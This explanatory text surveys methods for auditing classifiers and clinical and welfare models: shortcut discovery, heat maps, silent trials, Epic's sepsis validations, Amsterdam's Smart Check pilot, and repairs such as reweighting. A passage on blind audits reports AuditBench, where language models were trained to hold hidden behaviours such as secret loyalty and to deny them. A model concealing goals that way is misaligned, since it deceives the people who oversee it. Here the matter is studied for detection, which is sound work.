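The text classifiers that websites use to filter comments usually give no reasons for their decisions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes an automated search for those reasons. A language model reads training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The program can then run this code on thousands of examples to check whether each pattern predicts a label, and whether it still does in a separate set of examples.

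A model may not use a pattern even if the pattern predicts the label. The program therefore looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and checks whether the model predicts that label unusually often. If it does, a language model edits the pattern out of the text while preserving the meaning, and the program measures how much the prediction changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Of ten patterns that predicted the label, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a similar model with more extensive training, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten, yet neither model relied on it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar result for artificial data used to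 train language models. A classifier could detect a telltale pattern in the data, but there was no measurable sign that models exploited it. An audit that examines only the data can therefore flag patterns that the model doesn't use.

On film reviews, UNMASK found words that strongly predicted the label, but removing them had no significant effect in any of the 13 cases it could test. Ravuru and Srivastava count this as a success because words of praise or criticism are legitimate evidence of a reviewer's opinion. The edits also preserved that opinion, so other words could still convey it. The result shows that the model did not depend on the words that were removed.

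On online comments, six of the ten patterns UNMASK found contained words for groups of people, such as religious or ethnic groups. These patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked in the data, all but men and women, though UNMASK had no access to the annotations. A simpler method that ranks single words by how well they predict the label found only insults. However, UNMASK can only find patterns that fit a true-or-false rule about the text. Ravuru and Srivastava give topic and style as examples of what it can't find, so the formal tone that Arcuschin and colleagues found would be hard for it to detect.

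Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, tested a search for shortcuts in cases where they already knew the right answers. They trained sound classifiers on recordings in which the sound to be recognised always occurred with another: applause with laughter, dogs with clocks, birds with wind, cars with men's speech, and liquids with women's speech. Four of the five models learned the second sound as a shortcut. The liquids model, for example, had a balanced accuracy of 85% when women were speaking in the test recordings of liquids and 58% when they were not. The exception was the dog model, which did equally well with and without clocks.

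To find the shortcuts, the program silenced short stretches of each recording to see which ones affected the decision. It kept the most important tenth and had six audio models describe it. A language model then looked for descriptions that recurred across 30 recordings, and the program kept those that at least three audio models agreed on.

This clearly identified three of the four shortcuts: laughter, male speech and speaking. The program labelled the wind only as "Continuous Sound", so someone would have to listen to the recordings to identify it. It did not report a clock for the dog model. It also made some mistakes, such as describing applause as an explosion and a small dog's yelps as sneezing. A person needs to check such a list before acting on it.

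### Heat maps and people who don't know what to look for

The most familiar explanation for an image model's output is a heat map, which colours each part of the picture by how much it affects the output. If a lung-disease model relies on a scanner tag, the map should highlight the corner with the tag. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether such explanations help someone notice this reliance when they have no reason to suspect the tag.

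Researchers trained models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, and planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the planted feature to other pictures made the model switch more than 85% of its answers to that class. For a sound model, the figure was below 10%.

Heat maps of flawed models usually highlighted the tag when a picture contained it. When the picture had no tag, the maps gave no clear sign of a problem, so a tester who looked only at untagged pictures would probably miss the flaw. The maps were poor at revealing the blurred background. They also tended to highlight the tag in sound models that ignored it, which could lead a tester to reject a good model.

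The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw heat maps, some saw how strongly the model responded to named concepts, and some saw which training pictures had influenced it most. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned half of the participants about possible planted features. The table gives the median answers, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

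| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations made people less enthusiastic about the flawed model, but no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only people who saw the named concepts clearly rejected it. One of those concepts was the planted feature, so this method works only when someone already suspects the right feature.

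*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations can reveal unknown shortcuts, and argues that some may do so. But an explanation that contains a clue may still not help the person reading it, and a poor one can do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people who saw uninformative explanations predicted a classifier's decisions less accurately than people who saw none.

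More recent work processes heat maps before anyone looks at them. An average over a dataset can hide a shortcut that affects only some pictures or appears in different places. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore sort pictures into groups with similar patterns. They compare the regions the audited model relies on with those used by two other models, one trained to predict a sensitive attribute such as sex and one trained on data balanced for that attribute. In five datasets, they found several distinct patterns within the same data, with different error rates. The tester still has to name the attribute in advance, so the method is more useful for showing where a suspected shortcut operates than for finding an unsuspected one.

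### Looking inside the network

Some tools examine a network's internal signals instead of the picture. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a search for concepts that a vision model uses to recognise an object but that seldom appear with the object in unbiased pictures. The search needs no human annotation, and in a standard image model it found candidate misleading concepts for freight cars and hummingbirds. But it relies on the comparison pictures being unbiased, so it could miss a shortcut that also appears in them.

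False alarms are a problem here as well. Three detection methods always gave a positive result, so Cajas and colleagues also tried requiring at least seven of twelve methods to agree. On artificial data this removed the false alarms, but it would have missed a weak shortcut because only five methods detected it.

### Blind audits

A blind audit measures how well a search works. One team plants a flaw in a model, and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. When the flaw is a hidden preference in a language model, researchers call this an auditing game.

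Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models for *AuditBench*. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country, and was trained to deny it. A small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, working on its own, questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

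The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful tool gave the model many unfinished texts to complete, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another, based on a technique that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2025, made the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply and raised the rate to 53.2%. Tools that read or altered the model's internal signals generally did worse. Sparse autoencoders, which break those signals down into features a person can interpret, helped little. Changing the signals to make the model more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

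One reason is that the auditor did not always use good evidence well. Sheshadri and colleagues found that it sometimes neglected a tool, failed to separate useful results from noise, or did not turn those results into a correct guess. A more capable auditor might therefore get more out of internal features.

Models that predict medical risk seem easier to audit. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial and made 24 flawed copies. Each copy underestimated the risk for some subgroup, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or had an implausible jump at some age, blood pressure or time since the stroke. GPT-6 Astra audited the copies and could only submit invented patients and receive predictions. It was not told about the planted flaws, but it found them in 69 of 72 audits.

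It also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something real but too small to count, and 15% of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A hospital would need to verify every report before changing anything. Liu and Yang also wrote an ordinary program for the same job, and it found all 24 flaws. But they had designed it to look for those three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors, so its success is little evidence that it could find flaws nobody has imagined.

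Even a correct description of a model can mislead someone who takes it as a fact about patients. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the eight unflawed models. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random guesses.

### Planted flaws and natural ones

High success rates in blind audits probably overstate how well the same methods find natural flaws. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) compared natural and planted flaws directly in code for computer hardware. Twelve language models reviewed designs containing either a bug a language model had made while writing the code or a small error researchers had inserted into a correct version. The reviewers missed 28 of 504 natural bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The planted errors often changed a single symbol, while the natural bugs were surrounded by code written to look right.

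Planted flaws also tend to be large. Liu and Yang lowered the estimated risk for some subgroups from, for example, 60% to 36%. Many of the small jumps that failed their check would have changed a 60% risk by less than 4 percentage points. The unstated criteria that Arcuschin and colleagues found changed 3 to 5 decisions in 100, so a search that reliably catches large planted flaws could still miss most effects of that size.

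How easily a flaw can be found also depends on how researchers planted it. Some of the models in AuditBench learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and others from conversations that demonstrated it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of attempts on the models trained on documents. It helped much less on those trained on conversations, and hardly at all when they had stronger training in concealment. A natural flaw usually comes from ordinary examples, which resemble the conversations more than the documents, so it may be harder to find. But the developers of a well-intentioned system have not trained it to hide anything, which should make the flaw easier to find.

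Testers can estimate how sensitive their search is by planting flaws in copies of the system they plan to use. The flaws should be as small as the smallest effect that would matter, and some should be of kinds that the searchers did not choose.

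## Testing in new places, in silence and in a pilot

The checks described so far use stored records or invented cases. A system can pass all of them and still fail when used with different patients, equipment or staff. Testers look for such failures in three increasingly realistic settings: records from another place, live cases where nobody acts on the output, and a small pilot where the output affects people. More realistic tests cost more money, and a pilot can harm people, so it makes sense to find as many faults as possible before the pilot starts.

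### Records from another place

In an external validation, testers run the same model on cases from a new source, such as another hospital. Shortcuts that worked at the first hospital may stop working, and rules that scored equally well on the held-out test may give different results.

The pneumonia detector that could identify the hospital comes from a 2018 study by John Zech and colleagues, who used about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both collections had an AUC (area under the curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.93 on held-out X-rays from the same two places, but 0.82 on X-rays from Indiana University.

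A second network correctly identified whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai or the National Institutes of Health (NIH) more than 99.9% of the time. Using the institution alone to predict pneumonia, by ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues then varied the pneumonia rates in the training data. When the two institutions had equal rates, the pneumonia network did about as well in Indiana as on the held-out test. A tenfold difference in rates raised the held-out score but not the score in Indiana.

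An outside test can also expose a poor label. Epic Systems, which supplies software to more than half of American hospitals, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) tested the first version on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

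Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains the difference in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic's developers identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition. A hospital that repeated Epic's test with Epic's label might well have confirmed the company's figures.

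Later tests gave widely varying results. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, using more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that several of Epic's models had lower and more variable AUCs in outside studies than in the company's own.

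Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems that had retrained it. To compare the four fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

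| Health system | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one everywhere. The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7 to 14% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. But a good result at one hospital isn't enough for the next, because each may need a different threshold. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The figures leave out patients who met the definition of sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model is unreliable without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases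 at Michigan.

Wong and colleagues collected these data while the new model was sending alerts to staff. An alert could prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders were part of the definition of sepsis, so some predictions could have counted as correct because of the alerts themselves. Sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced the model, which suggests that this effect was small. Hiding the alerts would have removed the effect, but the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

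### Running the system in silence

In a silent trial, the system runs on live cases while testers record its outputs and nobody acts on them. Researchers also call this a shadow trial or silent evaluation (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial intelligence in context*). A silent trial has five steps.

1. Freeze the model and its threshold, and write down what result would count as a pass.
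2. Connect the model to live data, so that it receives only the information available at the moment of the decision.
3. Store its outputs where the staff making decisions can't see them.
4. Log missing inputs, delays, the number of alerts, and cases the model can't handle.
5. Wait for the outcomes, have people who have not seen the outputs verify them, and compare the two, overall and for each group.

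The second and fourth steps catch problems that are often hard to see in stored records. For example, an archived laboratory result may show the time the blood was drawn, even though the result reached the ward three hours later.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes how such a trial stopped a faulty model from reaching patients. The model examined ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicted which infants would need surgery for an obstruction. Its AUC on held-out images was 0.90. Between August and December 2020, the team ran it silently on new patients at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Its AUC on these patients was 0.50, and it flagged every kidney at the chosen threshold.

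The researchers considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to 0.84 without retraining. The team then retrained the model with the new cases added and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC reached 0.92. *AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparing the old and new data beforehand could have saved time.

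Kwong and colleagues also checked subgroups in the second trial and found that the model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every group they could measure, but some of the groups were very small. For example, a version that also used age and side caught all six obstructed kidneys in girls. Even if these had been independent cases, six out of six would be compatible with a true rate as low as 54%.

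The drop can also be modest. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London tested a model that predicts from the first day's records whether a child with heart disease will stay for a short time (one to three days) or longer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy was 88% on held-out records. Accuracy averaged about 78% when the hospital then ran the model silently on 1,052 admissions from January to June 2024.

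The share of wrong predictions nearly doubled, from 12% in testing to 22% in silent use, although Rigny and colleagues call the two results consistent. A different mix of patients can't explain much of this, because the model got worse on both kinds of stay. It recognised 79% of short stays and 91% of long ones in testing, but 70% and 82% in silent use. The model may still be good enough for planning beds, but the hospital should plan with the figures from silent use.

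In two silent trials of Epic's second sepsis model, the results depended heavily on what the testers counted. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 under three standard definitions of sepsis. With the definition used in training, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactic acid test, an early sign that someone suspects sepsis.

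*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the standard copy, without local training, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method takes each patient's highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began or, for a patient without sepsis, from the whole stay. This gave an AUC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. But a doctor who sees an alert doesn't know whether or when sepsis will begin. When the researchers instead tested, hour by hour, whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

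After an alert fires, hospitals often mute further alerts for that patient for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones. Other researchers found a smaller drop when they scored every prediction. Dutta and colleagues, for instance, got an AUC of 0.84 over eight hours. Local training may explain part of the difference. The method may explain another part, because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, so the model's score didn't benefit from most sepsis starting soon after arrival.

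### What silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (*Nature Health*, 2026), led by researchers at Adelaide University, was the first review of how hospitals run these trials. It found 891 articles from 2015 to 2025, of which 75 described a silent trial. Nearly all the trials reported technical measures such as the AUC or the share of correct alerts. Far fewer checked the system's outputs against what clinicians at the site had established about the patient, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The teams running the trials also gave relatively little attention to how staff would use the system or what patients and others affected thought of it.

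No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), Lana Tikhomirov, one of the reviewers, says that some trials used measures with no clinical value and others reported the bare minimum. Her colleague Melissa McCradden wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The Toronto trial was more thorough than most. It also measured how long the software took to use (under a minute) and surveyed families about the use of AI in their care.

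Only a test with real users can show what happens when people see a system's output, since even a thorough silent trial keeps it hidden from them. Joshi and colleagues argue that a medical AI system is an intervention, like a drug, and helps only if it changes decisions in a way that improves patients' health. An accurate warning may arrive too late to matter, add nothing to what the doctor already knows, or make her decisions worse. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which wrong suggestions from an AI system swayed radiologists reading mammograms, especially inexperienced ones. It also cites a trial in which doctors with access to a language model diagnosed no better than doctors without it, although the model alone did better than both groups.

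### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tested a system for screening welfare applications, first without consequences and then in a live pilot, and disclosed unusually full records of both. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model and its results. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the people involved.

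Under the old process, a caseworker read each application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, which would take over the first screening. The city wanted it to send investigators fewer applications, a larger share of which contained mistakes, and to treat groups fairly. It hoped to keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection, save €2.4 million and investigate fewer applicants who had filled in their forms correctly.

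The developers chose a readable type of model similar to the one Caruana and colleagues had built for pneumonia. Their model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. They left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The label recorded whether each case had been worth investigating, which the city acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to investigators.

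The city consulted its data protection officer, a city commission on personal data and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. The council's comments led the developers to reduce the number of features and drop age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

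Because the measures of fairness conflict, the city had to choose one. It chose the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the first model.

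| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants. The ratio of their false positive rates was 1.7. But a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch, so by that measure the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

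The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, a comparison few organisations make. The caseworkers were also biased, but in the opposite direction. They more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training cases according to the applicant's nationality and the label. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. In internal tests, the new model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the correction had widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, a gap the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that the model might still be unfair to particular combinations of groups, such as women with a migration background.

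### Why a score of 0.56 did not mean 56%

More than half of the cases in the training data were labeled "worth investigating", because they came from past investigations, for which caseworkers had already picked out the suspicious applications. The old process flagged only about 7% of all applicants. A score that is correct for the investigated cases will be far too high for applicants in general.

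The correction works on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen:

corrected odds = odds from the score × (true odds in the population / odds in the training data).

A score of 0.56 corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27. Suppose that half the training cases were positive, so the training odds were 1, and that 7% of all applications are really worth investigating, so the population odds are 0.07/0.93, or 0.075. The corrected odds are then

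1.27 × 0.075 = 0.096,

which is a probability of 0.096/1.096, or about 9%. If the true rate were 3%, the probability would be about 4%. For a flag to mean a 56% chance at a true rate of 7%, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94.

A 9% threshold makes sense if a missed case is considered about ten times as bad as a needless flag, but a city that wants fewer investigations is unlikely to weigh them that way.

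The figures for the first model imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in that sample were worth investigating and that the model flagged 44% of these. To illustrate the consequences, suppose it had the same error rates on 1,000 new Dutch applicants, of whom 70 were worth investigating. It would rightly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, so only 11% of its flags would be right, compared with 60% in the sample. In total, it would flag 27% of applicants, almost four times as many as the caseworkers did.

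This calculation assumes that 7% of applications were faulty, but that is only the share caseworkers flagged, and they may have missed some. It also assumes that the correct applications in the training data resembled correct applications in general. The ones in the training data probably looked more suspicious, since someone had chosen to investigate them, so the model's error rate on ordinary applications might have been lower. A silent trial on all incoming applications, with experts checking the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, would have measured both the share of faulty applications and the model's error rate.

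### The pilot and the end of the project

In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on live applications. Lighthouse dates the pilot from June to August, while the *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register gives April to July. The city kept several human checks. According to the register, one enforcement officer checked whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third employee made the final decision. The city also trained staff not to trust the model too much.

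The model processed nearly 1,600 applications and failed at both of its main aims. It sent more people to investigators than the old process had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal is harder to explain, because the change in base rate would, if anything, have produced the opposite result. In the sample behind the earlier table, 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating. To equalise the city's measure in such a sample, the model would need a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants as for Dutch ones. Nearly all live applicants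 have correct forms, so with those rates the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often.

Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%. That difference has a z-score of 1.8, just short of statistical significance. The pattern may also have come from the applicants or the investigators rather than the model, since the caseworkers' wrong flags had also fallen more often on women and Dutch nationals.

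The city could have tested this by having caseworkers screen some of the same applications independently, but accounts differ on whether it did. The Pulitzer Center describes a plan in which a human would review each application alongside the model. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted another 12 months of testing, but accepted that the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping it meant going back to caseworkers, whom the city had also found to be biased.

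The critics thought the city was trying to solve the wrong problem. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, but wanted the city to deal with rising living costs and its own distrust of welfare recipients. Elisabeth IJmker, a city council member, suggested that the money could have paid for more staff to talk to people. De Zwart asked why the city did not build a system to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Testing the model could not have resolved these objections, because they concern whether the city should have been profiling applicants at all.

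Lighthouse's analysis has its own limits. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned totals. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, but it had to trust them. The city also could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the corrected model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report. The totals covered eight characteristics one at a time, so Lighthouse could not use them to answer de Zwart's question about combinations of characteristics.

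### Running a pilot that can give an answer

A pilot burdens people who did not ask to take part. If a model wrongly flags 15% of 1,600 applicants, 240 people with correct applications may have to hand over their bank statements or wait longer for money they need. The pilot is easier to justify if the team has already fixed every problem that a silent trial could reveal and has designed the pilot to answer the remaining questions.

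The most useful precaution is a comparison group. A city could randomly assign half of incoming applications to the model and half to caseworkers. Both halves would contain about the same share of faulty applications and the same mix of people, so a difference in the results would reflect the screening. Investigators should not know who or what flagged a case, because knowing could affect how hard they look. To learn what each method misses, the city could also have experts review the paperwork for a random sample of unflagged applications, without contacting the applicants.

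Another design has caseworkers record their own decision on every application before they see the model's. This compares the two on the same cases and needs fewer applications, but it takes more staff time. Similarly, the hospitals that adopted Epic's second sepsis model left the first version running silently, so Wong and colleagues could compare the two versions on the same patients.

A stopping rule sets in advance what result will end the pilot, who will check for it and when. Suppose the old process is right in 40% of the cases it flags, and the city wants the model to do at least as well. The city could decide to end the pilot if 11 or fewer of the model's first 50 flags are right. A model that is right 40% of the time has only about a 0.6% chance of doing that badly, so the rule would rarely stop a good model. It would also limit how many people a bad one could harm.

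A tester who checks the results repeatedly needs a stricter significance level for each check. Five looks at the 5% level give about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% by the number of looks, known as the Bonferroni correction, keeps this chance below 5%.

A small pilot is much better at detecting a low success rate than at detecting bias. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 15% and 18.3%, a tester would need about 2,000 men and 2,000 women, more than twice as many applicants as Amsterdam had. A rule that stops the pilot only after a significant gap would therefore usually let a bias of this size continue. The tester could instead require evidence that any gap is below a stated limit before the system expands, which is closer to the standard that de Koning said the city could not meet. Requiring this evidence protects applicants better, but it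 takes a larger pilot, which exposes more people to the model before anyone knows whether it is fair.

Teams should also define success before they start. At Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues ran a 25-case pilot in which a second model showed intensive-care doctors the records of similar past patients. The doctors rated its usefulness at 4.2 out of 10 on average. The researchers argued that a middling score was a good sign because a very high one would mean the doctors had learned nothing new. That may be true, but they could have presented a score of 8 as a success just as easily, so the argument is convincing only if they chose the target range before seeing the ratings.

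## Repairing the rule and testing again

A repair has to match the fault the tests found. The health-risk score, for example, needed a label that recorded illness, because more data on spending would only have made it better at predicting spending.

| Fault | Repair | What to test first afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The label records the wrong thing | Choose or collect a new label and retrain | A second measure of the goal, at equal scores |
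| The rule relies on a shortcut | Collect cases that break the pattern, or retrain so that the worst-served group counts for more | Cases where the shortcut and the right answer conflict |
| The threshold suits a different mix of cases | Change the threshold | The number of flags and both kinds of error, on live cases |
| The system receives different input in use | Convert the input, or retrain on what it will receive | A new silent trial |

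Changing the threshold is the easiest repair because it needs no retraining, but it doesn't change how the rule ranks cases. A rule that ranks patients by their scanner tag will do so at any threshold. *Machine learning-based mortality prediction in critically ill patients with hypertension* describes repairs for sex bias at three stages: removing inputs that correlate strongly with sex before training, adding a penalty for biased predictions during training, and changing the threshold afterwards.

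Withdrawing the system is the right choice when none of these repairs can work. This can happen when nobody can record the outcome that people care about, when the input doesn't contain the evidence needed to decide, or when the harmed group is so small that nobody could tell whether a repair had helped. A team may also need to withdraw a system temporarily if it is hurting people during the repair, as OpenAI did when it went back to an older version of GPT-4o.

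### Reweighting the cases

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with a lung disease. Staff used the portable scanner for nearly all the sick patients and the fixed one for nearly everyone else. Reweighting gives each X-ray a weight of 250 divided by the number of X-rays with the same diagnosis and scanner, so that all four combinations count equally.

| Group | X-rays | Weight of each | Weighted total |
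|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, portable scanner | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |
| Diseased, fixed scanner | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Healthy, portable scanner | 10 | 25 | 250 |
| Healthy, fixed scanner | 490 | 0.51 | 250 |

A rule that follows the scanner tag is wrong about 20 X-rays, an error of 2%. After reweighting, those 20 count as 500, and the error is 50%. If the shadow on the lung gives the right answer for 85% of patients in every group, a rule that follows the shadow has an error of 15% both before and after reweighting. Training that minimises the weighted error will therefore favour the rule that follows the shadow.

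The drawback is that so much depends on 20 images. A standard formula for the effective number of cases is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 12,755 ≈ 78,

so estimates from the weighted data are about as noisy as estimates from 78 equally weighted X-rays. A large network can also memorise the 20 images and go on using the tag for everyone else. Collecting more X-rays from the two small groups would reduce both problems.

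### Training for the worst-served group

Group-robust training, or group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average error with the largest group error. If L₁ to L₄ are the average losses in the four groups, it looks for the rule that minimises

max(L₁, L₂, L₃, L₄).

In the example, the largest group error is 100% for the tag and 15% for the shadow.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe a version that trains on all groups at once but gives more weight to those with high losses. At each step, the program multiplies each group's weight by e^(ηL), where L is the group's current loss and η controls how fast the weights change, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. With η = 0.1, a group with a loss of 2 gains 21% in weight at each step relative to a group with a loss of 0.1.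 Ordinary reweighting instead uses fixed weights that depend only on group size.

This method also fails if the model memorises its training images, because the loss on ten memorised images is close to zero. Developers therefore stop training early and use a strong penalty on large weights. They can also add C/√n to the loss of a group with n cases, where C is a constant they choose. The amount added for a group of 10 is then seven times the amount added for a group of 490.

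Group-robust training protects only groups that someone has listed. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* proves that a group left off the list can have higher error than under ordinary training, though not every omitted group will. The paper proposes a method that needs no list. It gives extra weight to cases where the original model assigned a low probability to the right answer, and corrects the model's scores only along the few directions in which those cases vary most. On one collection of chest X-rays, the method raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 41.7% to 75.3%, while average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%.

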